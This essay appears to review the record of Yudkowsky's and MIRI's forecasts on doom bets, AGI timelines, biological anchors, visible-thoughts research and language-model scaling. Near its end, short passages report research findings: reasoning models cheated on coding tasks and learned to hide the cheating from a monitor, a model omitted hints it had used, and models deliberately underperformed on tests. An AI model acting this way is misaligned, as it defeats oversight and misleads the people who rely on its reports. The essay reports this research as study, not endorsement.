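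This was a joke, but it further weakens the bet as evidence. Yudkowsky wanted to lose and said so, which means he might have accepted odds he thought were bad. One commenter made this objection, adding that Yudkowsky could hardly have believed Caplan's winning streak would affect the future. Another complained that the stakes were trivial for both men.

Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added that when he imagined what favour to ask of Caplan's luck, his intuition was that the world not ending before 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask". That remark is better evidence of his outlook in 2017 than the $100 is, although it describes a feeling and can't be turned into a number. His statements about when AGI might arrive are more useful.

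A few months later, in an essay for Econlib (2017), Caplan wrote that a long betting record is much better evidence than any single bet. His own record was then 14 wins out of 14.

A bet about AI has since put that streak under threat. Caplan had bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got an A on a labour economics exam on which ChatGPT had got a D three months earlier.

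### Who gets credit in 2030

The public can only see this bet end in a win for Caplan, because nobody would be left to see Yudkowsky win. A LessWrong commenter imagined that 55% of possible worlds end by 2030. Caplan would then gain prestige in the other 45%, and Yudkowsky would gain it in none, even though he would be right in most worlds.

Survival would still count against anyone who had thought it unlikely, but it's hard to say how much it should count against Yudkowsky. The terms of the bet are compatible with his having put the probability of doom at 50% or at 6%. If Caplan's probability was close to zero, he would gain about one bit of credit in the first case and less than a tenth of a bit in the second.

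The deadline is also a problem, because a pessimist can lose the bet over timing but still be right about doom, which matters more. The LessWrong post *You Can't Really Bet on Doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses, and then sees a rogue AI cause the collapse in 2032. The post recommends betting on intermediate events instead, because a pessimist who keeps predicting those correctly will be much more convincing.

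A commenter on Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. This bet is closer to what Yudkowsky and Caplan disagree about, because it depends on whether such an AI would be fatal and doesn't require anyone to guess the year. The commenter was certain that future AI would be unaligned and would not destroy the world, so his main uncertainty was whether superintelligence would arrive at all.

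### The bet in 2026 and a new one with Greg Colbourn

The bet is still open as of December 2026, with just over three years left. US consumer prices rose by about a third between January 2017 and late 2025, so the $200, adjusted for inflation, had grown to about $270 by then.

Caplan has not become more worried. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet of the same form with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. He dismissed human extinction from AI with a "Bah!" and was pleased to be doubling his money in less than four years. He pointed out that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so people who fear it should think he is even more likely to lose now than they did then.

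This bet runs for only four years, so interest has less time to build up. Colbourn breaks even at a 46% chance of doom if the real interest rate is 2%, and at 39% if it is 5%. Accepting those terms would be fairly good evidence of what he believes if he cared only about the money, but he has had other motives for such bets. In 2024 he made a much larger one with Vasco Grilo, who gave €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027. Critics told him he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that his main aim was to show how seriously he took the danger. Colbourn does not work for MIRI, so neither bet belongs to its record.

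Caplan also says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is certain of doom, but it is weaker against somebody who thinks doom is 60% likely, because that person still has a 40% chance of having to live with the debts. People who read an exchange between Yudkowsky and Colbourn, in or before 2024, say Yudkowsky argued that a pessimist gains nothing from a prepaid bet if he sets aside the money for the repayment, and may be unable to pay if he spends it.

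People also don't behave as Caplan expects when death is much more certain. According to *You Can't Really Bet on Doom*, research on people with fatal diagnoses finds only moderate changes in how they spend, save and give, apart from higher medical costs. Soares has partly done what Caplan asks for by neglecting his retirement account, though not saving is much less risky than borrowing.

### The UFO bet

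In 2023 Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet that is much better evidence of his beliefs. A LessWrong user called RatsWrongAboutUAP thought the site's members were too sure that UFOs have ordinary explanations. That June, the user offered to pay people immediately in return for a promise to pay back a much larger sum if, within five years, a past sighting turned out to have an origin far outside the current scientific picture, such as aliens or time travel. The user would win if the community came to think it more than 50% likely that at least one sighting had such an origin.

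Yudkowsky staked $150,000 against $1,000 and said he didn't care to stake more at his level of wealth. He limited the bet to UFOs spotted before 19 July 2023, so that objects made by a later secret AI project wouldn't count. The bet's five years therefore run until about July 2028. A commenter in *Yet More UFO Betting* confirms that he took the bet, and notes that earlier bettors got better terms, at 50:1.

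He was confident because of what he thinks alien technology would be like. The blog post *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023) quotes him arguing that aliens who could cross interstellar space and stay hidden would not need to fly around in large, visible vehicles, because they could watch the Earth with robots the size of bacteria.

Here Yudkowsky received $1,000 and risked $150,000, so he breaks even if the chance of losing is 1 in 150, or about 0.67%. Earning 5% a year on the $1,000 would raise that to only 0.85%, because the possible loss is so much larger than the payment. He also did not want to lose, and whoever wins will be able to spend the money, so he probably thought the chance was below 1%.

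The bet is still open, and it tests Yudkowsky's confidence about UFOs, not his forecasts of AI. If his probability was exactly 0.67%, winning would put his log score only about 0.06 bits above that of someone who had said 5%. Losing would put it almost three bits below, and he would also lose $150,000.

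## MIRI's dates for AGI and its forecasts of its own research

Yudkowsky rarely names a year, though he did when he told Caplan that he could hardly ask for more than the world lasting until 2030. He explained why he seldom does so in an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay is more than a personal opinion, since MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended it and that December the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) referred donors to it for the institute's new views.

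### The fire-alarm essay

The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is a better sign of a real fire than an alarm, but people leave when they hear an alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

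He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. There would be signs that AGI was close, but people would always be able to argue about what the signs meant, and only a working AGI would make them agree that it was time to act.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do a thing, and that this feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Most AI researchers are in a worse position to forecast than Fermi was, because the date depends on what the leading project knows and they don't work there. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong,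 and he grants that plenty of people said "decades" and were right.

Yudkowsky also used a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. Another group, chosen at random, was asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 44 years. He took this gap to mean that the researchers had no real model of progress. A reader objected that the first group had just estimated when several particular occupations would be automated, and probably put "all occupations" later to stay consistent. That may explain much of the gap, but answers that depend so heavily on the previous question are still a poor guide to the date.

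The "no fire alarm" prediction has no deadline, and nobody can settle it until AGI exists. So far it looks right in one respect, because AI has improved enormously and people still disagree about how close AGI is. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. But Yudkowsky also thought that people might not feel free to say AGI was ten years away until the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. Many people say it now, so either AGI is very close or he was wrong about how long people would be embarrassed to say it.

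Two other passages have proved less accurate. Yudkowsky put a "significant chunk of probability mass" on there being little visible sign of AGI outside a secret project until it arrived, as with the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. Instead, companies spent years selling better and better AI to the public. He gave no number, so nobody can say how wrong he was. He also treated an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" as already an AGI. A reader later asked whether ChatGPT therefore qualified. Most people thought it didn't, so fluent conversation became another disputed sign of AGI, which fits his main thesis better than his remark about conversation.

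### The two-year challenge

Yudkowsky argued that if experts really know AGI is decades away, they should find it easy to name much smaller things that won't happen in two years. He had been in the audience for a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom were agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them for "the least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years. Nobody spoke at first, and then two panellists offered answers, more hesitantly than they had talked about AGI.

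One answer was a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was about Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half right, and programs were then scoring 50–60%. The panellist felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80% or 90% in the next two years.

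Programs reached about 70% within months. Yudkowsky praised the panellist for leaving a wide margin, but expected some nervousness with a year still to go. The forecast proved correct, as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, around the deadline. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% with a model they had trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences.

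The dishwasher forecast also held, at least as the panellist presumably meant it. But in 2008 Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues at Stanford had already described a robot arm that lifted items out of a dishwasher, and the panel set no resolution criteria, such as how many dishes the robot had to handle, in how many kitchens, or how often it had to succeed.

So both answers were right. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who called the two-year problem hard and the ten-year problem "laughably hard", and the Winograd forecast would have been wrong if it had covered one more year. But the panellists have little to be embarrassed about, and Yudkowsky didn't answer the question himself in the essay.

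### The dates MIRI staff have given

MIRI staff have still made some statements about dates, and five are listed here. They include statements by Bensinger and Soares from 2025 and 2026, and others from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) and Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). All five are open as of December 2026.

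| Date | Who | Statement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | MIRI | "medium-to-high probability" on there being no AGI by, for example, 2035 | 2035 |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky | a median that "seems to fall well before 2050" | 2050 |
| Late 2021 | Soares | about 85% that a certain kind of advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 2070 |
| 2025 | Bensinger and colleagues | "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away | about 2045 |
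| 2026 | Soares | more than 50% that humanity has less than a decade left | 2036 |

The 2017 estimate combined the views of researchers who disagreed. MIRI said that the average probability they gave to AGI before 2035 had risen moderately over the previous year or two, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. But a "medium-to-high" chance that AGI would not arrive by 2035 could mean 40% or 80%, so the chance that it would arrive by then could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%. Soares's 2026 statement implies that he gives more than 50% to AI powerful enough to kill everyone by about the same date. He has probably moved well away from the 2017 average, but that average is too vague to show how far.

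Only Soares's 85% is an exact figure. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had multiplied the probabilities of several steps to estimate about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. For a shorter version of the argument, Soares gave 85% to the relevant AI becoming feasible, 95% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy, and 95% to the unsafe ones then disempowering humanity. The product is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, which Soares thought was a bit low. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced Soares's comments as one of several public reviews of Carlsmith's report.

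Carlsmith had given the first step a 65% probability. If such AI becomes feasible by 2070, Soares will score about 0.4 bits better than Carlsmith, and if it doesn't, about 1.2 bits worse. By Carlsmith's definition, the AI has to make plans, understand what it could gain by having power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or engineering. The AI agents of 2026 arguably fit much of this definition already, so the question could resolve long before 2070. But Soares wrote that he would use his own concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition, so the two probabilities may be about slightly different events.

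Yudkowsky gave several reasons for not naming years. He considers it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also worries that his feelings on the subject might harm other people's mental health. He has a private sense of the timing, which he pushes somewhat later because events have tended to run slower than he expects. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022), which discusses the same essay, notes how few numbers Yudkowsky offers and cites the Caplan bet as a not wholly serious exception.

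Nobody can score Yudkowsky's refusal, because it contains no probability. Without one, his only hint, "well before 2050", is hard to use, since it fits AGI in 2027 about as well as AGI in 2038. He conceded that anyone who makes plans behaves as if they had a probability distribution, even if they never write it down, so he has a forecast of some kind that only he knows.

Yudkowsky's claim that other people can't time AGI either is easier to test. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky called this a sensible way to phrase an estimate and said it was too early to judge whether it was right. If Vinge turns out to be right, that will be some evidence that people can roughly predict the timing decades ahead, although one success among many failed forecasts could easily be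 luck.

### The argument over biological anchors

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and compared that with how much computation AI developers could afford each year. She based the first estimate on several "biological anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation done by all animal brains over evolution. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

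Yudkowsky thought the whole method was worthless. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that AI uses computation so differently from a brain that the brain's operations per second can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, just as its power consumption of about 20 watts can't.

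He also argued that Cotra's date was too late because researchers would look for more efficient methods and find them. If neural networks of the current kind would take until 2050 to reach AGI, somebody would probably invent something better before then. He thought current methods would be enough only if AGI came early, "probably" before "say 2040(???)".

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better at setting a bound than at pinpointing a date. If a known method would work by 2050, discovering a better one can only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky had already included a version of this objection in his essay, a dialogue, and partly conceded it. His revised position was that the biological estimate provided very little information and that, separately, Cotra's dates were too late on his own view of AI.

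Alexander revisited the dispute in February 2026 and found that each side had been partly right. Cotra's method had worked much better than Yudkowsky expected. Computing power drove most of the progress after 2020, and better algorithms acted like a multiplier on that computing power, as she had assumed. No new paradigm had made her calculation irrelevant. In 2024 AI companies began letting models compute for longer before answering, but Alexander doesn't think this was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

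Her date was still far too late by current expectations, mainly because she assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more productive each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Altogether, the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, compared with about 3.6 in her forecast and in a later version of her model.

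The effect of this is easy to work out. If AGI needs *F* times as much effective computation as there was in 2020, and the supply multiplies by *g* each year, the wait is

log *F* / log *g* years.

Raising *g* from 3.6 to 10.7 divides the wait by about 1.85, which shortens a thirty-year wait to about sixteen years. John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 version of the model that also lets AI speed up AI research, and got a date of about 2030.

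Although Yudkowsky had said that people should throw the model out of the window, with one or two corrected inputs it gives dates that many forecasters now find plausible. But he had also picked out the faulty input, the estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every two or three years. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue gives this estimate, he jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable number let the model arrive at thirty years. Cotra had based the estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

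A reader of Alexander's post thought social pressure might have fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would then have adjusted something else to keep it respectable. Alexander disagreed, saying she had little room to choose because the study was the only real attempt to measure algorithmic progress when she wrote.

Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky's reasoning for a date before 2050 was "basically on the mark". It seems fair to count this as a provisional hit on direction, because Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI, and her median of 2052 could still be right. If AGI came by 2031, nobody could compute how many bits Yudkowsky would gain on her, because he gave no probability for that date. Someone who had said 50% would gain 2.3 bits on her 10%.

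Yudkowsky also made a small technical forecast in the essay that turned out to be wrong. As an example of a method that needs less computation, he mentioned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text, but added that it was "not my mainline prediction" that they would go anywhere. They have since become standard. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time. The miss supports his larger argument, because a better algorithm got more out of the same amount of computation. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising, since he didn't want to speed up AI. He may therefore be more likely to discuss particular methods in public when he expects them to fail.

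### What MIRI expected of its own research

MIRI has been more willing to make numerical predictions about its own work. For several years it predicted how much progress it would make in each research area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later graded itself. Soares made the predictions for 2016 and 2017. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the results.

| Research area | 2016 predicted | 2016 achieved | 2017 predicted | 2017 achieved |
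|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty, and related problems | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting agents smarter than oneself | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI's design | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Soares got five of the ten exactly right and was off by one point on average. Repeating the previous year's grade each time would have given an average error of only 0.7. Ten grades are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that he could predict which areas were about to make progress. He twice predicted almost no progress on the problem of trusting smarter agents, which got a 4 both times.

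These predictions have deadlines and numbers, but MIRI staff graded them, so outsiders can't really check the grades. MIRI warned that new categories made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant took over the predictions for 2018 and expected grades of 2 and 3. MIRI does not seem to have published grades for that year.

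The grades also left out research that MIRI expected to keep private, and from 2017 this included the work its leaders were most excited about. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the aims of that work without the technical details. Almost all modern AI learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting networks work, but nobody understands them well. MIRI wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as widely useful as gradient descent and much easier to understand and align. It was hiring engineers to build software to test its researchers' intuitions.

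Soares warned that the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some at MIRI hoped the research might eventually offer a way to tackle all the basic problems of aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks.

Two years and one month later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported "less concrete progress than we expected". Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up on it partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

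This forecast should count as a miss, although "soon" has no exact meaning and a few staff members stayed on to try to rescue the research. The people who made the forecast knew the work better than anyone, and they abandoned it as their main project within about two years. They also reported the failure plainly, even though outsiders who had seen none of the research would have struggled to notice it.

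The same update also includes a budget forecast that outsiders can score. MIRI had expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million in 2020 but spent slightly more, largely because of pandemic costs.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million for a collection of annotated stories. It wanted to test the hypothesis that training language models to write out "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand and perhaps more capable, though greater capability was not the goal.

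The stories were text adventures, in which a player types an action and a narrator describes what happens next. Writers had to add what the narrator was thinking at each step. In MIRI's example, a player at a school of magic hears a shout. The narrator's notes record that a fire mage, Morven, is shouting at a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the school on fire. MIRI planned to train one mode of a model to write such notes and another to continue the story from them. People should then be able to predict the story by reading the notes and change it by editing them.

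MIRI offered $20,000 apiece for the first ten stories, each about 300,000 words long, and $1 million for a hundred more. It thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data and that, if so, GPT-4 or a later model might be able to. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AI having readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether such thoughts were possible.

The first acceptable partial story arrived within a couple of months, but MIRI never got the collection it wanted and closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that the project had seemed relatively promising but "still a longshot", and that MIRI had also hoped the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the data. MIRI never predicted that the project would succeed, so its closure does not count as a failed forecast.

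The hypothesis did much better than the project. Within days of the announcement, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that language models became better at long addition and at running computer programs when trained to write down their intermediate steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model could benefit from writing out its steps without retraining. Adding eight examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school maths problems from 18% to 57%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

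Models learned to reason in writing without 300,000-word stories. They had already learned enough from ordinary text to do it, and later models improved mainly by practising on problems with checkable answers. MIRI also underestimated how much visible thoughts would improve capabilities. It had first tried to run the project in private, in case the method made AI more powerful, and went public partly because it considered the plausible gains "relatively modest". That judgement was about its own data, but reasoning in writing became one of the biggest advances since GPT-3.

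The results are mixed on understanding, which was the goal. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could often catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning, because the reasoning model sometimes wrote that it was going to cheat. When they heavily penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The same year, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time when it had used one. MIRI deserves credit for choosing an important question early, but it gave no probability for the answer, so its prediction can't be scored.

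## How far language models would scale

When MIRI offered a bounty for annotated stories in 2021, it thought that GPT-4 or a later model might be able to use them even if GPT-3 couldn't. Its leaders therefore assumed that language models might keep improving. Yudkowsky doubted that making the models bigger would lead to AGI, and in 2023 he said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected. He never gave a probability or named a level at which progress would stop, and most of what people know about his expectations before 2020 comes from later recollections.

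### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the same logarithmic score used to compare two forecasters. The loss on a token is two bits if the model gave it a probability of 25%, and one bit if it gave it 50%.

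In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power *C*, provided they also enlarge the model and its training data. With a constant *c*, the curve is roughly

*L* = (*c* / *C*)^0.05.

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, an 11% cut. This can't go on forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor,

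*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the loss uses natural logarithms. The 1.69 is what would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. They also found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

Neither formula predicts which tasks a model with a given loss can do. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved about half of a set of two-digit additions, and the full version, with 175 billion, solved all of them, which nobody could have predicted from the loss curve. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking. If a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets a ten-digit answer right 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%, so a steady improvement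 in accuracy per digit can look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are marked. The jump is still real for someone who needs a correct proof, because every step has to be right.

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. GPT-4's performance on a test called hindsight neglect was harder to predict. The test gives a model the odds and outcome of a bet and asks whether the bet was wise given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

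Someone could accept the scaling laws and still doubt that bigger models would become generally intelligent. A reader of Yudkowsky's debates thought the loss might well level off, because there could be kinds of thinking that GPT-style models can't acquire, but thought it would be very strange if the loss kept falling as predicted and the models didn't seem any smarter.

Yudkowsky doesn't think that learning to predict human text limits a model to human intelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a system able to predict him very accurately would need to be at least as smart as he is, and probably smarter, because it would be a different kind of mind playing his part. A commenter on *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a LessWrong thread about another of his 2023 interviews, disagreed and asked how pure imitation could produce anything new. Someone replied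 with an idea from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model matching the best human in every field could combine those skills and go further than any of those people.

### Before GPT-3, and when it came out

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, so people should stop presenting them as a revolutionary new idea. He added that nothing in particular followed from the failures. He also rejected the argument that neural networks should work because brains do, since copying one feature of the brain may leave out whatever makes it intelligent.

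Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, cited one of these posts in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) as explaining why Yudkowsky didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then corrected this to say that Yudkowsky was dismissing an analogy with the brain. A commenter still thought Pope was "misunderstanding and misrepresenting" the argument. The commenter seems to be right that the posts contain no forecast that neural networks would fail. The posts do indicate that Yudkowsky didn't expect neural networks to succeed soon, but almost nobody did in 2008, when reading handwritten digits was one of the things they did best.

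By 2016 AlphaGo had made Yudkowsky take neural networks more seriously, though he still thought AGI might need something else. He made no known dated forecast about GPT-2 or GPT-3 before OpenAI announced them in 2019 and 2020. In a discussion of language models in autumn 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind". He said that, with his view of the future, he could know such things only in rare flashes.

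In a comment in late 2021, Yudkowsky listed Dario Amodei among the few people he had noticed making correct bold predictions about AI. Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had predicted that stacking more layers would produce those models "instead of just asymptoting and petering out". GPT models are neural networks built from many similar layers, and people often call enlarging them "stacking more layers". Yudkowsky also told Ngo that GPT-3 was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction".

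The credit seems deserved. Outsiders can't check what Amodei said in private, but he and Kaplan published their curve four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and GPT-3's loss came out close to it. Gwern, who took scaling seriously, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, including Gwern, were surprised that such an enormous increase in size didn't run into diminishing returns. Amodei's record also has weak spots. According to a LessWrong commenter, he seemed to think in 2013 that neural networks would not tend to have goals of their own and would be easy to confine to answering questions.

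Yudkowsky's best-known reaction to GPT-3 at the time was a July 2020 tweet about a story written with it, in which a character called John fails to learn how to balance brackets. He wrote that this could possibly be "the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is". GPT-3 continues a text with whatever seems likely to come next, so it might have understood brackets and predicted that John wouldn't. Yudkowsky offered $1,000 if OpenAI could show whether this had happened.

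A LessWrong reader tried to find out with AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3. The reader had GPT-3 play a brilliant mathematician, a calculator and a Python environment, but it couldn't balance brackets reliably in any of these roles. GPT-3 was most likely just bad at balancing brackets. Another commenter was 99% sure that nobody had the tools to settle the question by looking inside the network, and guessed that Yudkowsky also expected nobody to claim the bounty.

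Yudkowsky's question was hardly a forecast, since he had said he didn't want to sound alarms prematurely, but it was a good one to ask early. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that several models deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests after reading that a high score would have consequences they were trying to avoid.

### What he said in 2021

In an online question session in September 2021, after GPT-3 but before GPT-4, Yudkowsky said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalize, and how fast such systems improve with more computing power. This also changed his view of takeoff, and he could now imagine AI reaching or passing human level without improving itself, then staying for a while at some interesting level short of superintelligence.

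In the same session he said that "GPT-3 doesn't scale", so he expected an AGI to have more in common with MuZero. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, by building its own model of each game and searching through possible moves. On its face the remark is badly wrong, because GPT-3 was the best example at the time of a system that improved with scale, and he had just said how fast such systems scale. He may have meant only that GPT-3 couldn't use extra computation once it was trained. A trained MuZero plays better when it has longer to search, but GPT-3 did a fixed amount of computation for each token, so running it on a faster computer would not improve its answers to difficult questions.

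His conversation with Ngo supports this reading. Ngo pointed out that it was hard to give neural networks more computing power while they were running. Yudkowsky replied that architectures with this problem were "liable to need better versions invented of them", plausibly before anyone could scale them to general intelligence. o1 and the other reasoning models, which did better when they reasoned for longer, appeared about three years later. This looks like the best thing he said about language models in 2021. He gave no deadline or probability, and the reasoning models are still transformers that learned first from text, so a critic can fairly call them an extension of GPT-3. But someone who expected researchers only to keep stacking layers would not have predicted them.

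He was more sceptical about the layers themselves. GPT-3 didn't convince him that someone could "straightforwardly extend the GPT architecture" to 300 trillion parameters, train it on 10 trillion samples and get human-equivalent performance. Developers have since trained far smaller models on that much data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 1/450 as many parameters as Yudkowsky's imaginary model. Models of late 2026 beat most people at a great many mental tasks. They needed better training methods as well as scale, so they don't strictly refute him. Still, few people who shared his doubts in 2021 would have guessed that models a small fraction of that size could do so much.

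Yudkowsky also doubted that language models were useful. In September 2021 he told Christiano and colleagues that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that can deal with 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3's bigger problem was that it was dumb. If Yudkowsky had been right, smarter models would have stayed in small niches until they became reliable. They still make things up, but more than a billion people use them. People can usually check a letter or a piece of code before they use it, whereas a driver can't safely take over in the 1% of situations the car can't handle.

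His guess that DeepMind would get AGI first fits his preference for systems like MuZero. The guess is still unresolved, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which built their businesses on language models, are at least level with Google.

### What he said about GPT-4

In February 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but before GPT-4's, Yudkowsky said of ChatGPT on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, "This thing alone cannot end the world" (*Full Transcript*, a written version of the episode). This cautious statement was correct. He also thought, though, that some of the money pouring into AI would probably accomplish something.

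OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Around the end of the month, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not get all the way to AGI. He now thought GPT-4 had gone "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and said people should notice and admit such mistakes. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. At about the same time, he told Patel more mildly that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had expected the paradigm to reach.

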